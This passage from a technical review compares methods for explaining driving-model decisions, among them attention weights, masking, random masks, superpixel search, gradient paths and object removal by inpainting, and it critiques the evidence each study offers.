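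Last did worst on both measures at every threshold. Rollout had higher precision than Sum but lower recall. Rollout multiplies the layers' weights together, so an object tends to need high weights in many layers to score well, whereas in Sum high weights in a few heads are enough. Sum is therefore better at detecting objects whose influence runs through a small part of the network, but it also includes objects with a few stray peaks.

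Lusvarghi and Gozalvez link much of this pattern to the high weight PlanT 2.0 puts on the car ahead, which it may have learned from PDM-Lite, the rule-based driver it imitates. PDM-Lite sets its speed with a formula based on the distance and relative speed of the vehicle in front. On a straight single-lane road, that vehicle is usually the only one that could matter, so flagging it gives excellent recall. But if it's travelling as fast as the ego vehicle, removing it hardly changes the plan, so the flag is wrong. On a wider road, two slow cars may block both lanes. In one example from Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, both cars were relevant, but attention picked out only the one in the ego vehicle's lane.

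They offered this as a possible explanation but didn't retrain the planner on a different expert to check it. I think a simpler explanation would also fit the same figures. The planner has to process the speed of the car ahead to determine whether that car should affect the plan, so the car could get a high weight even when it has no effect.

### Problems with the comparison

The cut-offs are high. An object that slows the car by 1.5 m/s, a quarter of the car's speed in the running scene, counts as irrelevant, as does one that shifts the planned path by 1.4 metres. Some of the supposed false alarms probably had real effects below the cut-offs. The noise comes from the order of the object list, so averaging the plan over many orders could allow lower cut-offs. I expect that would raise precision, though recall might fall.

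However, the high cut-offs mean that every relevant object Sum failed to flag had a large effect on the plan, changing the speed by more than 2 m/s or the path by more than 1.5 metres. At intersections with one relevant object, Sum missed it about one time in seven.

I'm less convinced by the recall figures for two relevant objects. With $\beta = 1.1$, the rule stops at the first drop of about 10%, which may often come right after the top object. A method that always flagged exactly one of the two relevant objects would score 50%, and the measured values are between 47.6% and 48.6%. So the fall from 85% to 48% may be due more to the stopping rule than to the weights. It would help to know how often the two relevant objects ranked first and second.

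The scores also give more weight to steering than to speed. Twenty of the 22 plan tokens belong to the path, so an object that affects only the speed gets most of its score from tokens unrelated to braking. The relevance formula treats speed and path equally. Averaging the two groups of tokens separately before adding them would be easy to try.

Finally, the reference is a removal test, which can miss an object when another one would have stopped the car anyway, as Lusvarghi and colleagues argue in their other paper. Attention could flag such an object correctly and still be marked wrong. All the scenes are also simulated and come from one planner, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a camera-based car. Even so, the misses at intersections are hard to reconcile with the practice of naming the top-weighted object as the reason for an action.

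### Where attention is still useful

The main argument for using attention weights is speed. The original PlanT needed about 11 milliseconds to produce a plan on a desktop graphics card. With 30 objects in view, a removal test takes 31 runs, or about a third of a second if they run one after another. The attention weights are available after the first run. Processing several counterfactual scenes at once narrows the gap, but a vehicle that must decide in real time which objects to track most carefully may not have the spare computing capacity to do so.

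Attention also works reasonably well in simple scenes. If the car brakes on a straight single-lane road, an engineer who wants to know why can sensibly start by removing the flagged object. Using attention to narrow down which objects to test by removal is riskier at intersections, because the engineer will never test an object that was ruled out beforehand.

A small model trained on the results of counterfactual tests may eventually be a better shortcut. Lusvarghi and colleagues trained one to predict how far an object would displace the planned trajectory. It takes 0.9 milliseconds per object on an ordinary processor, but so far they have trained it for just one T-junction, with no traffic lights and only vehicles on the road.

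## Masking parts of the image and rerunning the model

Attention can suggest which parts of an image to test, and masking is the simplest way to test them. A researcher covers a region, reruns the model and checks whether the action changes. This intervention needs no list of objects, so it works on any camera image. But something has to fill the covered area, and the model may react to whatever is put there.

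### Kim and Canny's causal filter

Kim and Canny (2017) brought the idea into driving research in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They first trained a network to steer from a front camera, using the same convolutional layers as Bojarski and colleagues. The network divides each image into a grid of 200 locations, multiplies the features at each location by an attention weight, and predicts the inverse turning radius. Adding attention did not make the steering noticeably worse. On one test set, the average error was 2.44 to 2.56 degrees, depending on the settings, compared with 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention.

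The second stage tests the attention map:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and draw 500 random points from it, so that more points land where attention is high. Time is a third coordinate, so a region can extend over several frames.
2. Group the points with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points lying close together and discards isolated ones.
3. In each frame, draw a convex hull around each cluster, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around the points.
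4. Set every pixel inside the hull to zero, which is black, and run the network again.
5. Keep the cluster on the map if masking it made the steering prediction worse, and delete it otherwise.

Kim and Canny used about 16 hours of video from three collections, recorded in California, mostly on highways in clear daylight. In the recordings from the company Comma.ai, 62% of the attended regions were spurious, meaning that masking them had no real effect, compared with 58% in those from a Hyundai research centre. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to include anything that might matter. Road signs often stand among trees and bushes, so attention gives the foliage a high weight, and later layers determine that it contains no sign.

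The exact percentages depend on how large an effect must be to count, and Kim and Canny's description of the test gives no threshold. The test also measures the loss of accuracy relative to the human driver's steering. If masking a region moved the steering from slightly too far left to too far right by the same amount, the error would not change, and the region would be classed as spurious even though it affected the output. Comparing the steering with and without the mask would avoid this. Overdetermination can also cause errors. A network that can follow either lane marking would keep steering correctly with one of them masked, so the filter could delete both.

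### Scoring every region with random masks

Kim and Canny's filter tests only regions that received high attention. To test the whole image, one could divide it into 64 rectangles and mask each in turn, which takes 65 runs including one on the unmasked image. But a rectangle may cover only half of the slow car, and the model may still recognise the car from the other half.

Random masks get around this by covering many rectangles at once. In *RISE* (2018), Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko presented a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It starts from a coarse grid, keeps or drops each cell at random, and enlarges the result to the size of the image, which gives the mask soft edges. After $N$ masks, the score of region $i$ is

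$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_k)\,M_{k,i},$$

where $x$ is the image, $M_{k,i}$ is 1 if mask $k$ leaves the region visible and 0 if it hides it, and $\mathbb{E}[M_i]$ is the average of those values. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The output $f$ must be a single number, such as the planned deceleration. For a trajectory, one can use minus the distance to the original plan. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the soft edges, $S_i$ is simply the average output over all the masks that leave region $i$ visible.

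In the running example, the car brakes at 4 m/s² when everything is visible, at 3.2 when the slow car is hidden and at 2 when the red light is hidden. We assume that it doesn't brake at all when both are hidden, and that the pedestrian makes no difference. If every combination of hidden regions is equally likely, the light scores (4 + 3.2)/2 = 3.6 and the slow car (4 + 2)/2 = 3.0. The pedestrian scores 2.3 despite having no effect, because that is the average output over all the masks. Subtracting the average output when the region is hidden gives clearer scores of 2.6 for the light, 1.4 for the slow car and 0 for the pedestrian, with the ranking unchanged.

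Each mask takes one run of the model. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also gives thousands as the typical number. So many are needed because every other region is changing at random too. If half the cells are visible in each mask and the output has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across masks, the difference between the average outputs with a region visible and with it hidden has a standard error of about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of masks. With $\sigma$ = 1 m/s², 100 masks give an error of 0.2 m/s² and 4,000 masks give 0.03 m/s². Even with 4,000 masks the map is coarse, because each cell of an 8 × 8 grid on a 1600 × 900 pixel image is 200 pixels wide, far larger than a distant traffic light.

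### Searching six cameras at once

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, replace the random masks with a search. They study three driving models, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, which each take images from six cameras and plan a trajectory. The method cuts the images into superpixels, small patches of similar colour that tend to follow the edges of objects, and puts the patches from all six cameras in one pool $V$. It then gives any set of patches $S$ the score

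$$F(S) = -\lambda_1\lVert \tau(x_S)-\tau(x)\rVert + \lambda_2\lVert \tau(x_{V\setminus S})-\tau(x)\rVert,$$

where $x_S$ shows only the patches in $S$, $x_{V\setminus S}$ shows everything else, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term measures sufficiency, or how close the plan stays to the original when the model sees only $S$. The second measures necessity, or how far the plan moves when $S$ disappears. Yang and colleagues want both because a set of patches can be sufficient without being needed, and hiding a set can upset the plan merely by disturbing the image.

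The search is greedy. It tries every patch, keeps the one that raises $F$ most, and repeats with the rest. A patch's attribution is how much it raised $F$ when the search added it. Ranking 60 patches takes 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 evaluations of $F$, or 3,660 runs, because each evaluation takes two runs. Yang and colleagues save time by ranking groups of neighbouring patches first and then the patches inside each group. With 20 groups of three, this would take 210 + 120 = 330 evaluations, or 660 runs.

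It took 174 seconds per scene on GenAD and 1,270 seconds (about 21 minutes) on UniAD. EAGLE, which does the same kind of search without groups, took an hour and three-quarters per scene on UniAD, and RISE took 26 minutes.

To compare the maps, Yang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring patches first and tracked how quickly the plan stopped matching the original. The deletion score summarises this, and lower is better. On BridgeAD it was 0.42 for RISE, 0.21 for the grouped search and 0.15 for EAGLE. Some of the advantage over RISE comes from the design of the test, because the grouped search chooses patches by masking them and measuring the change in the plan, and the deletion test does much the same with the same masks.

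### Whether the maps predict bad plans

Yang and colleagues also asked whether a model is more likely to plan badly when its plan depends on a small part of the camera images. They reduced each map to three numbers. Attribution entropy is low when a few pixels hold most of the score. Spatial variance is low when the score is bunched together within each camera image. The Gini coefficient is high when one or two cameras account for most of the score.

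They then fitted simple statistical models to predict planning error and collisions in the nuScenes validation recordings. Planning error was the ADE between the planned trajectory and the one the human driver took. A collision meant that the planned position of the ego vehicle overlapped a recorded object. For comparison, they made the same predictions from ten measurements of the scene, such as the ego vehicle's speed and the number of objects nearby.

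| Predictor | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Error (rank correlation)** | | | |
| Attribution maps | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Ten scene measurements | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| **Collision (AUROC)** | | | |
| Attribution maps | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ten scene measurements | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The attribution results still predicted collisions on scenes that Yang and colleagues had kept out of the fitting, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.78. AUROC is the chance that a plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a plan without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they flagged the tenth of those plans with the highest risk scores, they caught about 40% of the plans with the largest errors, compared with 10% for a random choice.

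The attribution maps contain some information about planning errors, but not enough to rely on. On UniAD, the ego vehicle's speed alone had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the planning error, higher than that of the maps. Speed correlates with the error partly because any mistake in the plan covers more metres at higher speed.

The results also support the explanation less strongly than the prediction. If depending on a small part of the view made plans risky, attribution entropy should have predicted errors in all three models. It was the best predictor of the three numbers on BridgeAD and UniAD, but on GenAD its correlation with the error was only 0.04, and most of the predictive power came from spatial variance. Difficult scenes may instead cause both the unusual maps and the bad plans. The models were also tested only on recordings and never drove. A warning takes several minutes to compute,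 which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is too slow for live monitoring.

### What to put in the hole

The main objection to all these methods is that masked images are unlike anything in the model's training data. If a grey rectangle covers the slow car, the model may treat the rectangle as an obstacle and brake just as hard, so the car gets a score of zero. If the same rectangle covers empty road ahead, the model may brake harder, which makes the road seem important.

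Kim and Canny cover one region at a time, but RISE may hide half the image, and a sufficiency test can hide nearly all of it. When so much is hidden, the plan may depend very little on the images. A driving model that also receives the vehicle's speed could plan to continue straight with every camera blank, and on a straight road this might match the original plan very well. Hiding every patch and measuring how far the plan moves would be a useful check.

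Painted shapes can change a driving decision. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, studied a network that uses a single image to choose whether to go forward, brake, turn left or turn right. Their attribution suggested that the network had chosen to go forward partly because of a green reflection on a building. To follow this up, they painted red circles into the front view, and the network took them for traffic lights. They report that the circles led to wrong decisions in 27.6% of the validation set. A grey patch looks less like a traffic light than a red circle does, but the network clearly didn't need a realistic object to react.

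The choice of fill affects which mistakes are likely:

| Fill | What the model sees | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Black | A dark shape with hard edges, conspicuous in daylight | The model reacts to the shape, perhaps as a dark vehicle |
| Grey | A patch that blends into asphalt but stands out against sky or trees | The size of the disturbance depends on where the region is |
| Mean colour of the whole image | Much like grey, but adjusted to the lighting | Similar to grey, perhaps milder at night |
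| Mean colour of the region | A flat patch that keeps the region's main colour | A red light may leave a reddish patch, so its effect looks too small |
| Blur | A smudge with no hard edges | A red glow or a car-shaped blot may survive, so the effect looks too small |

A stronger blur removes more of the object, but the result approaches a patch of mean colour. No fill is best everywhere. Grey, for example, may be adequate for a pedestrian on asphalt but poor for a traffic light against the sky. Yang and colleagues replace the hidden pixels with "a baseline value" but don't say which, so it is hard to judge how much that choice affects their maps.

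A control patch would help separate the two effects. After masking the slow car, one can put a patch of the same size and fill on a nearby piece of empty road and measure how far the plan moves. If it moves about as far as it did for the car, the test provides little information about the car. Repeating the test with a second fill would also help, because a score that disappears when a blur replaces the grey fill probably came from the patch. With models that divide images into tokens, one can leave out some tokens instead of painting over pixels, as in a version of RISE described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. This avoids choosing a fill colour, but an image with missing tokens may be just as unfamiliar to the model.

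### Two ways to avoid the patch

Shi and colleagues have proposed two methods that do without patches when computing the scores. Both add up gradients along a path between two versions of the input. In *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, the path $\mu(t)$ begins at a version that lacks the information behind the decision and ends at the real scene. The score of feature $i$ is

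$$\varphi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\mu(t))}{\partial \mu_i}\,\frac{d\mu_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

The scores add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path. An ordinary gradient can be zero when the slow car is already close enough to stop the vehicle, but a path that moves the car into the distance crosses the stretch where the planned speed rises, so the scores still reflect the car's effect.

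In Shi and colleagues' method, the starting version serves the same purpose as the grey patch, but it is a set of values in a hidden layer of the network rather than a picture. They adjust the layer's values until the score for the chosen action drops just below the level expected by chance, and they limit how far the values can move. They compared this with starting from zeros or random noise on a network that chooses among four actions. When they removed the least important features first, their starting version preserved the decision best, scoring 0.84, compared with 0.77 for zeros and 0.74 and 0.78 for the two kinds of noise. The choice of how to represent "nothing there" therefore still matters, even without a visible patch. Each image took about 29 seconds.

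Shi and colleagues used grey patches to check other methods. When they covered regions they thought those methods' maps had wrongly highlighted, the score for the decision barely fell and sometimes rose. This suggests that the maps were misleading, although these grey patches are open to the same objection as any others. Shi and colleagues did not test whether their own attributions predict planning errors. They also tried their method on TransFuser, a model that plans waypoints, but judged those maps only by eye because their measures need a single score. The distance between two plans could serve as that score.

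The other method, in the paper with the red circles, describes a scene as elliptical blobs, each standing for something like a car, a traffic light or a stretch of road. An image generator turns the blobs back into a picture. The blobs let Shi and colleagues trace a decision to a named part of the scene. They can also delete a blob, have the generator redraw the picture, and see whether the decision changes. The redrawn image has no grey hole, but the generator took about 20 days to train on two graphics cards. It learned from a single collection of American driving videos, and Shi and colleagues are unsure how well it would work on other scenes.

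## Removing one object at a time

Removing a whole car or person gives a result that is easier to interpret than covering part of an image does. A driver would understand a result such as "without the pedestrian, the vehicle would have kept going". The test also takes one extra run per object, instead of a run for each of thousands of random masks. However, someone has to find every object, work out which pixels belong to it and produce a believable scene without it.

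### Which object made the driver stop

Li, Chan and Chen (2020) set out a simple version of the procedure in *Who Make Drivers Stop?* They used the Honda Research Institute Driving Dataset, 104 hours of recorded human driving. "Go" means that the driver carried on, and "Stop" means that the driver stopped, yielded or swerved because of something on the road. They trained a model to predict one or the other from about a second of video. For a clip in which the driver stopped, the procedure is:

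1. Detect the vehicles and pedestrians in each frame, and link the detections of each object across frames into a track.
2. Mask one track in every frame and delete it from the list of objects.
3. Run the model again and record its confidence in Go.
4. Put the object back and repeat with the next one.
5. Name the object whose removal gave the highest confidence in Go.

In symbols, the procedure names

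$$k^* = \arg\max_k\; P(\text{Go}\mid s_{-k}),$$

where $s_{-k}$ is the clip without object $k$.

The deletion in step 2 has two parts because each object enters the model twice. The network computes one set of features from the whole frame and another from each object's box, then combines the frame's features with the average of the objects' features. Deleting only the box would leave the pedestrian visible in the frame. To hide the pixels, Li and colleagues use partial convolutions, which compute each feature from the unmasked pixels only, so they don't need to choose a fill colour.

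The procedure always selects an object, even if no object was decisive. If the model's confidence in Go were, say, 0.05 for the running example, 0.12 without the slow car and 0.06 without the pedestrian, the procedure would select the slow car, although the model would still predict Stop without it. The procedure cannot select the red light, because Li and colleagues assume that the cause is a vehicle or a pedestrian. They left the dataset's stops for red lights and stop signs out of their tests. Anyone using the method elsewhere should check whether removing the selected object raises the confidence above 0.5, which would change the prediction to Go.

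### Training the model with objects missing

A network trained only on complete scenes may behave unpredictably when part of a scene is masked. Li and colleagues therefore masked objects during training too. Whenever a Go clip contained more than one object, they removed one at random and kept the label. They reasoned that a driver who carried on with a pedestrian on the pavement would also have carried on without that pedestrian.

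They couldn't do the same with Stop clips, because removing the object that caused the stop might change the right answer, and they had no labels to show which object that was. Even with labels, they couldn't simply change the answer to Go, since a driver stopped behind another car at a red light would still be waiting if that car disappeared.

Training with masks helped in all four situations tested. The largest gain was for parked vehicles, where accuracy rose from 24.7% to 39.8%. For crossing pedestrians, it rose from 18.9% to 27.0%.

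However, the training procedure may have a side effect. As Li and colleagues describe it, every Go clip with more than one object contains a mask, and no Stop clip does. A network could learn to associate the mask itself with Go, and then masking any object would raise its confidence in Go. The network can't have relied on the mask alone, because a later version trained in the same way also became more accurate on unmasked clips. But one of their examples is consistent with this side effect. When they masked the members of a group of pedestrians one at a time, the model gave a high confidence in Go each time, although the others were still there. When they instead painted background over each person and ran the same model without a mask, the confidence was lower.

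Li and colleagues suspect that partial convolutions weaken the features of neighbouring pedestrians. A learned link between masks and Go would explain the result equally well. A control patch on empty road would help distinguish these explanations, since there would be no neighbouring pedestrians whose features could be weakened.

### How often the method named the right object

*DROID* (Li, Chan and Chen, 2021) extends the earlier work. Its model takes nearly seven seconds of video as input, accounts for where the driver intends to go, and represents road features such as crosswalks and traffic lights. The removal step is the same.

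Both studies count an answer as correct if the chosen object's box overlaps the labelled box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The accuracies below are averages over ten overlap thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 5.5% |
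| 2020, highest attention weight | 36.5% | 21.2% | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| 2020, Kim and Canny's masking test, adapted to objects | 41.9% | 21.5% | 34.6% | 62.7% |
| 2020, removal | 43.0% | 27.0% | 39.8% | 81.0% |
| DROID, highest attention weight | 25.0% | 9.6% | 18.7% | 57.4% |
| DROID, removal | 32.5% | 12.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

The lower figures for DROID do not mean that the newer model is worse, because Li and colleagues trained it on all four situations, whereas in 2020 they trained a separate model for each. A model trained only on congestion has a much easier task, since the answer is nearly always a vehicle in front.

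The last two rows give the fairest comparison between removal and attention because both use the same trained network. Removal did clearly better for crossing and parked vehicles. Li and colleagues report that removal "significantly outperforms" attention in every situation, but in congestion the difference was 0.1 percentage points. At the 0.5 threshold, removal found 13 of the 84 labelled pedestrians and attention found 11. Li and colleagues think the model does poorly on pedestrians because the training recordings contain about 17 detected vehicles for every pedestrian.

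The labels also identify the cause of each stop only indirectly. Annotators knew the general reason for the stop, such as a crossing vehicle, and marked the closest object of that type. If three people were crossing and the driver was turning left, the driver may not have been waiting for the closest one. So the accuracy partly measures agreement with the rule of choosing the closest object.

### Whose stop the removal explains

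The vehicles in these recordings had human drivers, and the model only imitates them. If removing a pedestrian changes the model's prediction from Stop to Go, the pedestrian mattered to the model, unless the mask itself caused the change. The result explains the human driver's stop only as far as the model resembles the driver.

Good predictions are not enough to show that a model resembles the driver. DROID's model correctly predicted Go or Stop in about 93% of test cases, but it could predict a stop because of the car in front when the driver had actually stopped for a pedestrian. Nobody can replay the scene without the pedestrian to see what the driver would have done. In one failure that Li and colleagues describe, the driver was about to turn right and had stopped for one car, but the model misjudged where the driver was going and the procedure identified a different vehicle. That vehicle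 may well have caused the model's prediction, even though it was not why the driver stopped.

Engineers can avoid this problem in a self-driving vehicle by removing objects from the input of the model that drives it. The problem would return if they trained a separate Go/Stop model on the vehicle's recordings and explained that model instead, which they might do because the smaller model needs less computation. DROID needs about 0.15 seconds per object on an older graphics card, so a scene with 20 objects takes about three seconds.

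### Comparing removal with what people would watch

In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) applied removal to LAV, a model that takes laser scans of the surroundings and plans the ego vehicle's trajectory as 20 future positions. To remove a car, they deleted the laser points inside its three-dimensional box. Their removal score is the sum of the squared distances between the planned positions with and without the car.

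Deleting a car's points from a laser scan is simple, but it may not remove every trace of the car. The laser can't pass through the car, so the scan contains no points from the road behind it. Those points are still missing after the deletion, and a network could respond to the gap.

Gupta and colleagues also changed the predicted motion of the other vehicles, making each one stop abruptly, speed up or change lanes, and checked whether its new path came too close to the ego vehicle's. Earlier near-collisions scored higher. They varied the ego vehicle's path in the same ways. Each vehicle's final score was the larger of its removal score and its collision score. The collision score is computed without rerunning LAV on a changed scene, so it measures whether a vehicle could become dangerous, not whether it affected the plan.

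For pedestrians, the method used only the distance to the ego vehicle. This agreed almost perfectly with the human labels, but the dataset contained only 45 important pedestrians.

The labels came from 188 people with American driving licences, who watched short overhead videos of simulated traffic in CARLA. They drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over driving when the video ended. At least five people saw each of the 409 videos, and an object counted as important if three or more of them marked it.

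| Score | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Every object equally important | 0.159 |
| Removal alone | 0.466 |
| Attention weights from PlanT | 0.572 |
| Changed motion alone | 0.621 |
| Closeness to the ego vehicle | 0.630 |
| Removal and changed motion combined | 0.710 |

Average precision is high when the important objects rank near the top. Removal alone did worse than ranking objects by distance. This is unsurprising because the labels mark objects people would watch, not objects that changed LAV's plan. A car in the next lane may deserve attention because it could move into the vehicle's lane. Leaving out the simulated lane changes lowered the combined score from 0.710 to 0.565, more than leaving out either of the other two changes in motion.

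Disagreement with the labels can still help find faults. In one scene, removing a black truck made LAV plan to slow down, so the truck's high score was correct as an attribution. Gupta and colleagues treat the planned slowdown as an error in the predicted trajectory and suggest that such cases could show where a driving model fails.

### Painting an object out of a camera image

Removing an object from a real camera image usually requires inpainting. A detector finds the object, a segmentation model outlines it, and an image generator fills the outline with something plausible, such as more asphalt or the shopfront behind a pedestrian. The result looks much more like an ordinary street than an image with a grey patch.

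An object's outline often doesn't cover everything that needs to be removed, because a car also casts a shadow and its brake lights may reflect off a wet road. Manalu and colleagues compared three removal tools by asking five people to rate the edited images for realism, complete removal, leftover traces and damage to the rest of the picture. ObjectClear, which can also edit shadows and reflections outside the outline, averaged 4.61 out of 5, while the other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers then checked the edited images and rejected any with obvious traces, such as the red glow of a tail light with no car attached. These checks can't rule out small flaws that people overlook but that still affect a driving model's output.

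When a model uses images from several cameras and times, removing an object means editing every image where it appears. For Alpamayo-R1, Manalu and colleagues made 1,403 masks to remove 164 objects, an average of about 8.6 per object. They chose objects mentioned in the model's own text because they wanted to test that text.

Painting out an object also leaves the behaviour of other road users unchanged. If the slow car is removed from the scene, a vehicle braking behind it will still brake, now for no visible reason. *VOID* (2026) describes a video model designed to predict how the rest of a scene would have moved without the deleted object. For example, something the object had been blocking may carry on moving. The first version of the video often gets the broad motion right but deforms the moving objects. Using such a model for attribution would change what the score measures, because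 it would include the object's indirect effects through other road users.

### Removing 3,062 objects from nuScenes

Panda and colleagues ran one of the larger inpainting studies, using a method they call Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis. For each of 210 nuScenes scenes, they chose the front-camera frame with the most detected objects. They then used Google's Gemini image generator to remove each object separately, producing 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. The driving model was Alpamayo 1, which NVIDIA previously called Alpamayo-R1.

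For each image, Panda and colleagues average $K$ sampled trajectories and then compare the two means:

$$\bar p_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{k,t}, \qquad \mathrm{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \bar p_t^{\,\text{edited}}-\bar p_t^{\,\text{original}}\rVert.$$

The average deviation, AD, is the ADE between the two mean trajectories, and the final deviation, FD, is their FDE. Averaging reduces the effect of a single odd sample, but it can hide changes in the model's uncertainty. If removing a pedestrian made the sampled trajectories spread out around the same mean, AD and FD would both be zero.

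The results varied by type of object:

| Object | Number | Mean AD (m) | Middle half of AD values (m) | Mean FD (m) | Share ranked first in their scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085–0.763 | 1.889 | 19.1% |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117–1.003 | 1.454 | 0% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089–0.703 | 1.419 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071–0.624 | 1.399 | 7.7% |
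| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059–0.643 | 1.318 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059–0.565 | 1.022 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054–0.393 | 0.984 | 5.0% |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029–0.316 | 0.759 | 0% |

For comparison, Manalu and colleagues found that blanking all the cameras moved the same model's plan by an ADE of 3.24 metres, though on different recordings. Removing a typical car moved the plan far less. A few removals moved it by several metres, with an AD of 7.8 metres for one car, and these raised the averages above the typical effect.

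Buses and trucks ranked first in their scenes much more often than other common objects. Across all objects, 210 of 3,062 ranked first, or 6.9%. Traffic lights and people ranked first only slightly more often than that, so the evidence that Alpamayo gives them special importance is fairly weak.

The colour of a traffic light seems to matter. Removing a red light gave a mean AD of 0.758 metres, compared with 0.229 metres for a green light. This makes sense, since a red light gives a vehicle a reason to stay stopped, while a vehicle with a green light would often continue without it. Panda and colleagues could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. The overall average implies that the other 412 had a mean AD of between 0.40 and 0.56 metres, well above the green-light figure. Many of those lights may have been red, or the model may have reacted to something other than the signal,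 such as the edit itself.

Larger objects tended to have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.25 between an object's area in the image and its AD. The top-ranked object in each scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second-ranked covered 13,932, and those below fifth place covered fewer than 5,000. Nearby objects look bigger and are more likely to be in the way, so accurate attributions should show some of this pattern. But removing a bus also requires inpainting much more of the image than removing a distant pedestrian does. Panda and colleagues argue that realistic inpainting lets them attribute the changes to the missing object instead of to flaws in the edit. Inpainting patches of various sizes on empty road, as a control, would test that assumption.

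### Rankings that change from run to run

Panda and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times with different random seeds. The rankings changed considerably between runs, which suggests that the scores did not depend mainly on the objects. Only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank by AD, and 39.7% of top-three objects stayed in the top three. Rankings by final deviation were about as unstable, at 6.4% and 39.5%. An object's rank varied by an average of 4.7 places across the three runs.

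These rankings are better than chance. In a scene with 15 objects, about the average number, random rankings would vary by around 7.5 places. But an engineer who ran the test twice would often get a different top three the second time. Panda and colleagues describe their measures as "seed-stable" in the introduction, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

Panda and colleagues interpret the instability as a sign that Alpamayo rarely relies on a single object and responds to the scene as a whole. That may be true, but random sampling could produce the same pattern. A distance can't be negative, so noise gives even an irrelevant object a positive score. If the sampled positions at one moment had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, and each mean covered six independent samples, two means from the same image would be about 0.36 metres apart on average. That is slightly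 more than the average AD for a car. The standard deviation and sample count here are invented, because the paper doesn't report $K$ or the spread of the trajectories. Using the same random numbers for both images would reduce the gap.

One can find the noise floor by running the original image again with a new seed and calculating the AD between the two mean trajectories. Panda and colleagues do not report such a rerun, so we can't tell how many of the 3,062 removals had a real effect. This uncertainty matters most for the strange cases, such as the tennis racket.

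The missing rerun also makes another of Panda and colleagues' findings hard to interpret. In 49.3% of cases, removing an object brought the best of the sampled trajectories closer to the one the human driver took. They see this as evidence that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical object. But if the removals had shifted the plans at random, one would also expect about half to land closer.

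The input may be an even bigger problem. Panda and colleagues gave the model one still image from the front camera and set the other cameras to zero. According to NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model is meant to receive four frames from each of four cameras, and NVIDIA trained it mainly on that arrangement and tested it on no other. So even the plan for the unedited scene was based on input unlike most of the model's training data.

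A single frame also contains little information about movement. The model couldn't compare the two pedestrians' positions over time, so it could only infer their movement from their posture and where they stood. The higher ranking of the pedestrian who had already crossed, above one stepping into the vehicle's path, may therefore reflect the test more than how Alpamayo behaves on the road.

The newer *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) would be a better choice for a front-camera test because NVIDIA lists it as supporting different numbers of cameras. It would still need several frames to judge movement.

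### Following a removal through the network

Panda and colleagues also looked at where in the network removing an object makes a difference. Alpamayo has a vision encoder, a language model with 36 layers, and the action expert. At each layer, they compared the internal values for the original and edited images using 1 minus the cosine similarity. This measure is 0 when the two lists of values point in the same direction, and it grows as their directions diverge.

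For the vision encoder, the paper reports negative differences of around one ten-millionth. These look like rounding error, because 1 minus a cosine similarity can't be negative, but the paper takes them to mean that the inpainted area is more self-consistent than the original. It would also be odd if the encoder barely reacted to a missing bus, because everything the language model learns about the image comes through the encoder. There may be a problem with how this stage was measured.

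The language model's results are more plausible. The differences at the removed object's position stayed flat until about layer 15, then grew to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks by the last layer. For cars and bicycles, they stayed near zero. Removing a bus changed the values for the rest of the image more than those at the bus's position. A bus hides a lot of the street, so the model may have reinterpreted the surroundings, but the street generated to fill the gap could also have caused the change.

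Panda and colleagues then looked at the last token before the hand-over to the action expert. They split the removals in two ways, by whether the change at this token was above or below the median, and by whether the removal had a large or small effect on the distance between the best sampled trajectory and the human driver's path:

| Change at the hand-over | Small effect on the trajectory | Large effect on the trajectory |
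|---|---|---|
| Small | 33.1% | 16.9% |
| Large | 16.9% | 33.0% |

If the change at the hand-over and the effect on the trajectory were unrelated, each group would contain about 25% of the removals. So a large change at the hand-over makes a large effect more likely, but with many exceptions. In the top right group, which Panda and colleagues call silent, the removal changed almost nothing at the last token but still moved the trajectory, by as much as 1.18 metres in one scene.

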